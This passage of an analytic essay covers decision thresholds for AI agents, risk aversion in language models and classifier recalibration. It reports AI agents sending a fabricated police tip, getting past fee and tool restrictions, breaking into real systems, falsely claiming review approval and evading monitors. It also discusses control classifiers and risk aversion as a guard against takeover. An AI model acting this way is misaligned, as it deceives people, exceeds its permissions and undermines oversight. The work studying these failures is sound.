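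The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better. Uber had switched it off in autonomous mode because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car would have avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in a closed-course test with a crash dummy, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

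Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with these changes:

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before emergency braking | 1 second | None |
| Hard braking just to soften an impact | No | Yes |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off | On |
| Earlier positions of a relabeled object | Discarded | Kept |
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Check on the operator's attention | Occasional video review | Camera that sounds a chime and reports to a supervisor |
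| Top speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. But the cars were now driving a one-mile loop at low speed with improved software, so the result doesn't show whether the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph in 2018.

Better recognition probably matters more than the braking rule. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. No threshold would have worked well for the old system at that point, because it did not predict that she would be in the car's path.

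### Claude on real websites

A software agent can also take actions that it cannot undo, such as submitting a form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unwanted actions on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic sorts the cases into four categories: running commands on a server with a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing a token or fee requirement for access to data, and bypassing the limits of its own web-fetching tool.

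In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), it wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields empty. A made-up tip does no harm on a mock website, but on a real one it can waste detectives' time or lead them to suspect an innocent person.

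Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact, but it still cut off web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). In the cases involving restrictions, Claude met an obstacle that should have made it doubt it had permission. It could have stopped and reported the problem, but it looked for a way around the obstacle.

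### Three explanations

One possible explanation is that Claude learned its threshold in training that didn't penalize errors. If training rewards finishing the task and has no penalty for an unwanted action, $C$ is zero and acting is always better than asking. A model trained this way might keep acting too readily even when it recognizes that the setting is real.

A false belief that the setting is a test could have the same effect in a model with sensible thresholds, but the belief would have to be very strong to justify acting without asking. With the costs used above, an agent that is 90% sure it is in a test has a 10% chance of facing a cost of 20 for an unwanted action, which brings the expected cost of such an action to 2.18. So it should act without asking only if it is more than 95% sure that the action is wanted. That threshold falls to 75% if the agent is 99% sure it is in a test,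 and to 50% if it is certain.

The model may also have had no rewarded way to stop. As with questions, a model cannot follow a threshold unless declining is an available response. If an agent cannot ask, and ending the task without a result loses $F$ points, it should act when

$$p > \frac{C-F}{1+C}.$$

With $C = 20$, the threshold is 95% if stopping loses no points and 48% if it loses 10. At the lower threshold, an agent can accurately estimate the harm it might do and still act when the action is more likely than not to be unwanted.

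Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same task with and without clear evidence that the setting is real, and with and without a way to stop that counts as an acceptable result. If the evidence alone makes the model stop, a false belief about the setting was probably responsible. If the model stops only when it has an acceptable way to do so, it lacked a good alternative. If neither has much effect, the most likely cause is a threshold that the model learned in training. Retraining copies of the model with a penalty for unwanted actions would test this last explanation directly.

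### Evidence from more serious incidents

Some of this evidence comes from four earlier incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and they were online. Anthropic re-ran the models from points partway through three of the incidents and changed the information they were given.

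Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Clearer evidence that the setting was real did not meaningfully change its actions, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This counts against the explanation that it simply mistook the setting for a simulation, because a model with a sensible threshold should have become more careful as the evidence mounted.

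The task may also have produced the belief. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the internet was real, but on most re-runs it kept going.

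Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed the attack was allowed because the company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its main error was therefore overestimating $p$, the probability that the action was wanted. Its threshold was also too low. With a higher one, it would have checked such a weak assumption before attacking a real company.

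The fourth incident most directly supports the explanation that the model had no way to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied this case as deeply as the others, so it is unclear whether the model would have stopped for good if it could have.

Anthropic also looked for causes in training and found no single one. Biased reasoning appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards did not directly encourage it. This is weaker evidence about whether the model learned to treat harmful actions as minor. Overall, the evidence suggests that Mythos 5 had a low threshold for acting and that Opus 4.7 misjudged whether it had permission, so one explanation is unlikely to cover every case.

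It is also uncertain how much of this applies to the October cases, which Anthropic considers significantly less severe. Some of those cases came from internal use rather than evaluations, and a model doing ordinary work has less reason to think it is being tested.

### What agents think a test rewards

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested more directly whether models behave differently when they believe they are being tested. They studied how six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use, which is the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved well only when watched.

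Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Their results improved substantially when they were told the correct objective of the test and got substantially worse when they were told an incorrect one. The models that most often stated a wrong objective also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

These results suggest that an agent's belief about its setting matters mainly because of what it implies about the payoffs. An agent that recognizes it is in a test may treat a restriction as part of the problem to solve if it thinks the test measures whether it can finish the job, but it has a reason to stop if it thinks the test measures whether it respects restrictions.

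Believing it is being tested seems to influence Claude's choices fairly often. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the models' behavior better or worse. Anthropic's written principles for Claude say that it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real", which is good advice when $C$ is 100 times as large outside the test as inside it.

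### How often agents go ahead

Several studies from 2026 measure how often agents take harmful or unauthorized actions when they could have stopped or asked.

| Situation | Model or data | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated version of a cybersecurity incident, severely harmful action | Claude Mythos 5 | About 80% |
| The same simulation | Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | About 30% |
| Coding tests, destructive action | Claude Opus 4.6 | 40–48% |
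| The same coding tests | Claude Mythos Preview | 18–25% |
| Real coding sessions, severe evasion of monitoring | Various agents | About 2% |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's assessment of the incidents. The exercise had no solution within the permitted systems, so an agent could succeed only by breaking the rules. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their 30% is hard to interpret because it may partly reflect a correct judgment that no one would get hurt.

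*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, gives the coding figures. For these figures, the testers wrote the start of the model's response, which can push a model toward an action it would not have begun by itself. Anthropic's monitoring found that, in normal use, Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses.

The last row comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), which covers 8,600 sessions with real users. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. At a rate of 2% of sessions, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day would have about 20 such cases daily.

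All these figures count actions an agent took, so they do not show whether it asked at the right times. As with refusals, a useful test needs both wanted and unwanted actions. It should also count needless questions and vary how much harm the unwanted actions do. An agent with suitable thresholds would ask much more often before deleting a live database than before deleting a temporary copy, even if it was equally sure of its instructions.

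### Asking someone who may not be paying attention

Developers can also stop an agent from outside. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that screens for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier's threshold for blocking an action does not depend on the agent's own risk tolerance.

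A monitor that relies on the agent's explanations is less dependable. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the models' written reasoning after the fact. These monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product would have stopped two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

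Both an agent's question and a classifier's alert depend on a person paying attention. The calculation so far is for a person who rejects every unwanted action. If the person rejects only a share $v$ of them, asking has an expected value of $p - 0.1 - (1-p)(1-v)C$. The table shows the thresholds when the cost of an unwanted action, $C$, is 20.

| Unwanted actions the person rejects | Do nothing below | Act without asking above |
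|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 70% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 92% | 99.0% |

A careless reviewer greatly raises how sure an agent should be before asking, but has little effect on how sure it should be before acting alone. If the reviewer approves half of all unwanted actions, an agent that is 80% sure an action is wanted should drop it instead of asking, because there is a 10% chance that the action is unwanted and the reviewer approves it anyway. Sending many trivial questions may also make the reviewer less careful, just as frequent false alarms make nurses less attentive. Designers can reduce the number of questions by letting the agent take low-stakes, reversible actions without asking.

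## Attitudes to risk learned in one setting and used in another

The thresholds described so far for answering, asking and acting all come from comparing average outcomes. An agent that follows them is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a sure $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing as equally good. Most people would rather have the sure $50, and many would take a smaller sure amount over the gamble. A language model can pick up a similar preference in training. A threshold that reflects this preference can be wrong in a new setting even if the relative costs of the two mistakes stay the same.

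### Expected utility and the certainty equivalent

Expected utility theory describes such preferences with a function $u(x)$, the value to a particular decision maker of having $x$ dollars. The decision maker chooses the option with the highest average $u$. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the decision maker is risk-averse. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the decision maker considers just as good. For a risk-averse person, it is lower than the gamble's average payoff. The difference, called the risk premium, is how much average payoff they would give up to avoid the risk.

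Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, use the function $u(x) = -e^{-\alpha x}$ with $\alpha = 0.01$ per dollar. An even chance of $100 or nothing then has a certainty equivalent of

$$-100 \ln\left(0.5\,e^{-1} + 0.5\right) \approx 38 \text{ dollars}.$$

An agent with this utility function takes a sure $39 over the gamble but prefers the gamble to a sure $37.

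Now suppose that acting wins $s$ dollars with probability $p$ and loses $s$ dollars otherwise, while doing nothing changes nothing. A risk-neutral agent should act when $p$ is above 50%, whatever the stake. For the risk-averse agent, the threshold is

$$\frac{e^{\alpha s}}{1+e^{\alpha s}},$$

which is 52.5% for a stake of $10, 73% for $100 and 99.3% for $500.

A risk-neutral agent would also use a threshold of 73% if a loss were 2.7 times as bad as a gain. One threshold is therefore not enough to tell whether an agent faces losses larger than its gains or is averse to risk. Multiplying all the payoffs by five distinguishes the two cases, because the risk-neutral agent's threshold stays at 73% and the risk-averse agent's rises to 99.3%.

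### A bet made once and a bet made ten times

Suppose an agent is offered a bet with a 60% chance of doubling its stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Each dollar bet returns $1.20 on average, so an agent rewarded for its average result in a single round should bet everything it has. If it starts with $100 and does this for ten rounds, it ends with $619 on average. But it ends with $102,400 in the 0.6% of runs where it wins every round, and with nothing in the rest.

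| Share of money bet each round | Average after ten rounds | Median after ten rounds | Chance of ending ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $122 | $116 | 63% |
| 20% | $148 | $122 | 63% |
| 50% | $259 | $71 | 38% |
| 100% | $619 | $0 | 0.6% |

If the agent bets a share $f$, each round multiplies its money by $1+f$ or $1-f$. Logarithms turn these multiplications into sums, so growth in the long run depends on

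$$g(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f).$$

Long-run growth is highest at a bet share of $f = 0.2$, where money grows by about 2% per round. Betting the share that gives the fastest long-run growth is called the Kelly criterion. Betting 50% raises the average amount of money by 10% per round, but in the long run the money almost certainly shrinks, by about 3% per round.

Betting everything is reasonable if the losses do not compound. Someone who splits $100 equally between ten simultaneous, independent bets ends with $120 on average and has only a 17% chance of losing money. The mistake is to reward a policy for single rounds and then use it where each round starts with the money left from the previous one. Rewarding the logarithm of the money after each round would fix this, because the best single-round bet would then also be 20%.

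### Ethical training and cautious investing

Training that involves no gambles can change how a model gambles. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on sets of about 60 examples of harmless, helpful or honest answers. They gave each copy $10 and let it bet any part of that on an even chance of doubling or losing the stake. They repeated this 100 times. The original model bet $6.98 on average. The harmless copy bet exactly $5 every time, the helpful copy averaged $4.98, and a copy trained on all three sets averaged $1.82.

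This bet has an average gain of zero, so a risk-neutral agent gives up nothing by betting less. A revised version of the paper, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng's *AI as Decision-Maker* (2025), uses a bet that is worth taking on average, with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it. Training on all three sets cut the average bet from $5.65 to $1.05, which reduced the expected gain from 88 cents to 16 cents. When $100 was available, the trained copy bet nothing.

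The trained model's score on an intelligence test barely changed, so the training had not simply damaged the model. The caution also persisted under some instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues told the models to love risk, the original bet $8.16 and the copy trained on all three sets still bet nothing. But the copy trained only on harmlessness bet $9.00, so a prompt can sometimes override the effect.

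Comparing the trained copies with the original does not show that the ethical content caused the change. Fine-tuning on fewer than 200 examples of anything might push a small model towards a stock reply, and the harmless copy's identical $5 bets look like such a reply. A copy trained on the same number of unrelated answers would be a better control than the original.

Across five models, the researchers estimate that a 10% rise in ethics scores reduces risk appetite by 2% to 8%. They ran each model 500 times but had only five changes in ethics scores to compare. Mistral's change was the largest, while GPT-4o already scored above 90% and hardly changed.

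The team also had Mistral read earnings calls from large US companies and predict changes in their capital spending on a scale from −1 to 1. The average prediction was 0.124 for the original model and 0.001 for the copy trained on all three sets. Ouyang and colleagues see this as excessive caution that could lead to underinvestment. But a forecast is an estimate of what a company will do, so it should not depend on the forecaster's attitude to risk. Either the training distorted the model's estimates, or it made the model find no relevant information more often, which counted as zero. In either case, adjusting the risk attitude alone would not fix the forecasts.

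Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tried to give models the risk attitude of a particular person. They used 400 invented personas and two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Llama classified 94.5% of the women as risk-averse and 24.5% of the men. Given $10 to invest, it put an average of $6.33 in stocks when playing a man and $5.11 when playing a woman. But the difference almost vanished when it chose between gambles and sure amounts.

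Liu and colleagues then trained the models to prefer statements that matched each persona's attitude, and tested them on gambles with new personas. The training mainly changed how heavily the models weighed losses, where a weight of 1 means that losing a dollar is as bad as gaining one is good. Llama's estimated weight fell from 0.42 to 0.16 for risk-seeking personas and rose from 0.32 to 0.55 for risk-averse ones. General knowledge scores did not change.

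Both shifts are in the right direction, but someone with a weight of 0.55 still minds losses less than they enjoy gains. The training labels also came from the models' own classifications, so this method would teach Llama to treat nearly every woman as risk-averse.

### From small gambles to enormous ones

*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes making AI agents risk-averse on purpose, as a defense in case they turn out to have harmful goals. A risk-neutral agent might prefer even a small chance of seizing enormous resources to any payment that people could afford, but a risk-averse agent may settle for much less, so people could pay it to cooperate. With $\alpha = 0.01$, for example, an agent would take a sure $231 over a 90% chance of any sum, however large, because its utility has an upper limit.

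Developers can safely train risk aversion only on small gambles, but it has to hold in enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The untrained model chose the safe option in 2% of the largest gambles. Fine-tuning on worked examples raised the rate to about 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and changing the model's internal activity while it ran raised it to 39%. The team found similar effects in four other models. Risk aversion carried over to some extent, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

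Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the decision as well as its size. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to behave as if such a description were always in their instructions. The training questions were open-ended and included no menus of numerical gambles. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on Zhang and colleagues' menus.

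The tests included decisions that were part of a longer document, required a tool call or used words such as "likely" instead of numbers. The best character-trained copies of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for copies trained on menus. The 90% and 95% figures slightly overstate how well character training works, because each is the best result from 12 descriptions. On the Gemma models, training on menus worked as well as character training or better.

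When the models could divide a budget freely, the copies trained on menus often put all of it on the gamble, the opposite of what they had learned. The larger character-trained Gemma model was too cautious on every gamble close to its intended threshold. A model can therefore pass a test in the format it was trained on without having learned an attitude that holds in other formats.

Where character training worked, it changed the models' choices and also made them agree more often with risk-averse statements about themselves. All four models became more inclined to take a smaller reward now over a larger one later, which was not a goal of the training. Their general knowledge scores changed by at most 1.5 points on average, within the range for control models trained on other descriptions.

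In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of its authors was not confident that a badly misaligned agent would stay risk-averse in situations far from its training, and doubted that anyone could be confident of this for any safety property. Another participant worried that agents might be too cautious to accept any deal, which would defeat the purpose of the training.

### Whether different tests agree

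Someone who chooses a model by its questionnaire answers needs those answers to predict what it will do with money. For the 2025 version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues gave 50 models five tests. Each model described its own attitude to risk, rated its willingness to take risks, made two kinds of standard gamble and divided money between stocks and bonds.

In one gamble, models that called themselves risk-loving bet more than neutral ones, but those that called themselves risk-averse did not clearly bet less. In the other gamble and in the investment task, only a risk-averse self-description made a clear difference.

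The models kept roughly the same ranking when the stakes rose tenfold and a hundredfold, and Ouyang and colleagues take this as evidence of a stable attitude to risk. But the ranking can stay the same even if every model becomes more cautious. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a gamble with an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its average value, in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. The table shows how much of that average each model would give up to get a sure payment instead.

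| Model | Average value of $10 | Average value of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | Within 4% of zero | Within 4% of zero |

At the larger stake, Claude Sonnet 5 would accept about $7.6 million instead of a gamble worth $10 million on average. A fund manager who tested it with $1,000 would underestimate how cautious it is with millions.

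Mikaelson and colleagues also tested 68 wordings of a choice between a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 switched to the sure payment at almost the same point regardless of wording. Claude Opus 5's switching point moved by about one token when the options changed places, and by 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure payments together or separately. The paper describes Opus 5 as the most stable model, but its figures measure variation, so Opus 5 is the least stable. These shifts change the choice only when the sure payment falls within a narrow range.

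The order of the options had a much larger effect on the later Opus 5.5, which often refused to choose. On a question about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

Most newer models seem to be stable because they calculate the average outcome of each option and choose the larger. This makes them predictable but less responsive to the situation. When the team placed gambles in different settings, such as medicine, farming and investment, the setting changed GPT-4o's choices in 10 of 21 cases but GPT-5.6's in only one, a pension fund. A model that always maximizes the average of a single choice would also bet everything in the repeated bet, though these tests did not include gambles that compound.

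Opus 5's choices were strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios, but some may not reflect a dislike of uncertainty. In one scenario, it could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. It chose the guaranteed 14, explaining that it did not value independence for its own sake. The benchmark counts this as extreme risk aversion, but a risk-neutral agent that saw no benefit in more autonomy could make the same choice.

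The pension fund case is harder to interpret. Opus 5 preferred a sure 6% a year for ten years to an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. It calculated that the gamble's typical growth was 6.9% a year, so even the Kelly criterion would favor the gamble. Its stated reason was about costs: a shortfall would hurt retired teachers who could not easily recover. However, Mikaelson and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

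Almost all of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices. People become more cautious when the money is real, and Mikaelson and colleagues cite studies in which models' stated preferences did not strongly predict what they did as agents. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) argues that some models have stable attitudes. It measures a model's general caution separately from how strongly the model reacts to rising risk, a difference that a test with a single level of risk would miss.

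### One attitude or the user's

When a model invests a user's money, the user bears the gains and losses, so the model should normally adopt the user's attitude to risk. Two people with the same forecasts can reasonably want different portfolios. Five of the nine models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested behaved differently depending on who would receive the tokens, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for themselves or another AI. Kimi K3 valued a gamble with an average payout of 10 tokens at 9.6 tokens when the payout was its own and at 7.8 when it was for a person.

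That adjustment is a guess about people in general, and guessing from a personal profile can produce stereotypes like Llama's. *Position* (2025), a paper on overcautious health advice, also objects to giving AI companies people's financial, criminal and mental health details. The user could instead tell the model what guaranteed amount they would accept in place of an even chance of $1,000. The answer would still be hypothetical, but it would at least be the user's own. If other people bear the losses, as the members of a pension fund do, the user's appetite for risk should not determine the decision.

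A single built-in attitude is easier to test, and it makes more sense for the agent's own resources. An agent could in principle be very cautious with its own resources and follow the user's attitude with the user's money, but current training does not keep the two attitudes separate. In Dhoot and colleagues' experiments, risk aversion about the model's own money spread in part to money for a user. With $\alpha = 0.01$, an agent that applied this attitude to a user's money would turn down an even chance of gaining $1,000 or losing $100, though few investors would want it to refuse.

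*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training one model to take the desired level of risk as an input. An operator could then change the level for each user without retraining, even to levels not in the training data. The operator would still have to check that the model's choices match the stated level, because Terven and colleagues' model did not follow its stated threshold after similar training.

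## How to compute a new threshold without retraining

A designer who can read a model's scores can put a new cutoff in separate code and leave the weights alone. The code is trivial, and nearly all the work goes into finding the right number. A sensible order is:

1. List the available actions and what can turn out to be true.
2. Ask the people affected how bad each mistake is compared with the others.
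3. Check whether the model's probabilities match frequencies in the target setting, and recalibrate them if they don't.
4. Correct the probabilities for the new base rate.
5. Compute the threshold from the costs.
6. Test it on labeled cases that played no part in the earlier steps.
7. Monitor it in use.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which covers 30 medical image tasks, recommends much the same sequence: estimate the new base rate, recalibrate, then set the decision rule.

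### Asking people about costs

To find the cost ratio for a sepsis alarm, an interviewer could ask doctors to imagine 20 patients with the same score, one of whom has sepsis, and ask whether they would check all 20. If they would check 20 patients to find one case but not 50, their threshold lies between 2% and 5%, so they treat a miss as 19 to 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

The question has to be about patients right at the cutoff, because the average alarm comes from a patient with a higher score. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. But if only one alarm in ten were right overall, the alarms would have no net benefit, because each case caught would prevent 9 units of harm and the nine false alarms that came with it would cause 9.

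Guesses about costs can change the cutoff a great deal, especially for small purchases. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, repeats Elkan's card-fraud example with other values. Refusing a legitimate payment costs 5 euros instead of 20 dollars, and refusing a fraudulent one gains 50 euros instead of 20 dollars. Ignoring the difference in currency, the cutoff for refusing a purchase of 50 falls from 23% to about 6%. For a purchase of 1,000, it falls only from about 4% to 2%, because the purchase amount outweighs the guesses. To improve its cutoffs, a bank should start by finding out how much it loses when it refuses a small legitimate payment and annoys the customer.

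### Turning scores into probabilities

The formula for the threshold works only on calibrated probabilities. To check calibration, a designer groups labeled cases from the target setting by score and compares each group's average probability with its share of positive cases. The groups near the new threshold matter most. If 10 of 100 cases with scores around 10% are positive, the true rate could be from about 5% to 17%, so a check of this size can reveal only large errors.

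Three standard methods correct a model's probabilities after training by fitting a curve to labeled cases. Two of them are easiest to describe in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at a probability of 50%.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant $T$, chosen so that the corrected probabilities best fit the labels. With $T = 2$, a probability of 98% becomes 87.5%, 90% becomes 75% and 50% does not change. The method assumes that the model is overconfident, or underconfident, by the same factor everywhere. In a yes-or-no task, it cannot correct a model whose probabilities are all too high.

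Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to the model's score $s$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = as + b.$$

This gives an S-shaped curve that can shift sideways as well as stretch. It assumes that the log-odds rise linearly with the score, which is true if the scores of positive and negative cases follow two bell curves of equal width.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being positive. It sorts the cases by score and merges neighboring groups whenever the group with higher scores has a smaller share of positives. If six cases, from lowest to highest score, are negative, negative, positive, negative, positive, positive, the middle two merge and get a probability of 50%. The two below them get 0% and the two above get 100%. Such extreme probabilities, each based on two cases, show why the method is risky with little data. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues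 cite earlier experiments in which isotonic regression overfitted more and performed worse than Platt scaling when data were scarce.

Often the only labels come from the source setting. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested calibration methods for this situation on eight image tasks, with real changes such as new scanners, hospitals or locations. Newer methods designed for such changes were not necessarily better than simple ones. For a single model, adding a few unrelated images (here, textures) to the calibration data helped most. Better calibration in the new setting often came with worse calibration in the old one. Without labels from the new setting, a designer cannot measure how much error remains.

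### Correcting for a new base rate

If only the base rate has changed, a designer who knows the new one needs no labels at all. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction, which follows from Bayes' theorem. Let $\pi$ be the old base rate and $\pi'$ the new one. For a yes-or-no decision, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

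$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

In words, multiply the model's odds by the new prior odds divided by the old.

Suppose a model is calibrated where half of all cases are positive, and someone uses it where only 5% are. The prior odds fall from 1 to 1/19, so the model's odds for each case must be divided by 19. A raw score of 0.5 now means a 5% chance. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold on the corrected probability is 0.1, or odds of 1/9. The raw odds must then be above 19/9, so the new threshold on the raw score is about 0.68.

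The cutoff was 0.5 with equal costs at the old base rate. The higher cost of a miss alone would have lowered it to 0.1, but positive cases have become so rare that the cutoff on the raw score rises above 0.5.

The table shows how each cutoff would perform on 10,000 cases, 500 of them positive. It assumes that the raw log-odds follow two bell curves of equal width and that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one 92% of the time. A false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9.

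| Cutoff on the raw score | Missed cases | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 5,123 | 5,200 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 1,507 | 2,220 |
| 0.68 | 133 | 805 | 2,000 |
| Never act | 500 | 0 | 4,500 |

Changing the cutoff for the new costs but ignoring the base rate is the most expensive option in the table, worse than keeping the old cutoff or switching the system off. At the best cutoff, about 31% of the alarms are correct, although a case exactly at the cutoff has only a 10% chance of being positive.

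In log-odds, the base-rate correction only adds a constant. Platt scaling fitted on a random sample of target cases already includes that constant in its intercept $b$, so correcting for the base rate again would count it twice. Temperature scaling adds no constant, so it cannot replace the correction.

The correction assumes that the proportions of positive and negative cases change between settings, but that the cases within each class look the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call this label shift and consider it reasonable when the condition causes the evidence. For example, an outbreak of pneumonia makes the disease more common but need not change what it looks like on an X-ray. Under covariate shift, the mix of evidence changes but the chance of disease given the evidence does not, so the model's probabilities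 are still right and the correction would make them wrong.

### When nobody knows the new base rate

The model's own predictions can reveal the base rate, with no labels from the target setting. Suppose that in the source setting the model flagged a share $s$ of positive cases and a share $f$ of negative ones. If it now flags a share $g$ of all cases, then $g = s\pi' + f(1-\pi')$, and so

$$\pi' = \frac{g-f}{s-f}.$$

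If a model flags 80% of positives and 10% of negatives, and it now flags 13.5% of all cases, the base rate is 5%. Using 13.5% as the base rate would give an estimate nearly three times too high.

Lipton and colleagues extend this calculation to any number of classes and prove that the estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate, even if the model is biased or uncalibrated. Their result requires that the change is a label shift, that every class in the target setting also appears in the source data, and that the model can tell the classes apart. With two classes, the last condition means that $s$ and $f$ must differ. If they are close, dividing by $s-f$ magnifies small errors, and if they are equal, the method is invalid.

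A failure of the label shift assumption is harder to notice. Suppose the true base rate is 5%, but a new scanner raises the share of negatives flagged from 10% to 12%. The model then flags 15.4% of cases, and the formula gives a base rate of 7.7%. Nothing in the unlabeled data shows that the scanner caused the rise.

*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) reports that a new scanner changed how often its models, which pick out dividing cells in tissue images, gave a positive answer. Label-free estimates of the share of dividing cells shifted in the same direction, but by more.

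Saerens and colleagues propose another method, which estimates the new base rate from the probabilities themselves. It starts with the old base rate, corrects every probability, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This is an expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm. They trained a neural network on artificial data with a base rate of 50% and tested it at other rates. When the true rate was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average, and the method based on flagged shares estimated 18.1%.

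Both estimates improved accuracy, from 90.1% without correction to 93.6% and 93.1%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true rate. But they can still give the wrong cutoff. If misses cost nine times as much as false alarms, the right cutoff on the raw score would be 0.50, while the two estimates give 0.39 and 0.33.

EM also depends on good calibration, although *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons found it the best method of its kind. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested EM on Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option in a list. They resampled five text datasets to change how common each class was, so label shift held by design.

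On the hate-speech dataset, EM reduced the average gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy only from 0.271 to 0.254. Recalibrating on labeled source data before applying EM reduced it to 0.071, so most of the error was unrelated to the base rate. In 31 of 35 combinations of model and dataset, calibration error rose more under shift with temperature scaling alone than with the raw probabilities.

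Jev had no training data for these tasks, so there was no old base rate to put into the formula. Iqbal and colleagues instead used its average prediction on unlabeled source cases. When they used the true source frequencies on the two datasets where Jev was worst calibrated, the error was higher than with no correction. The old base rate has to be the one the model's probabilities reflect, which for a language model may not be the true rate in any dataset.

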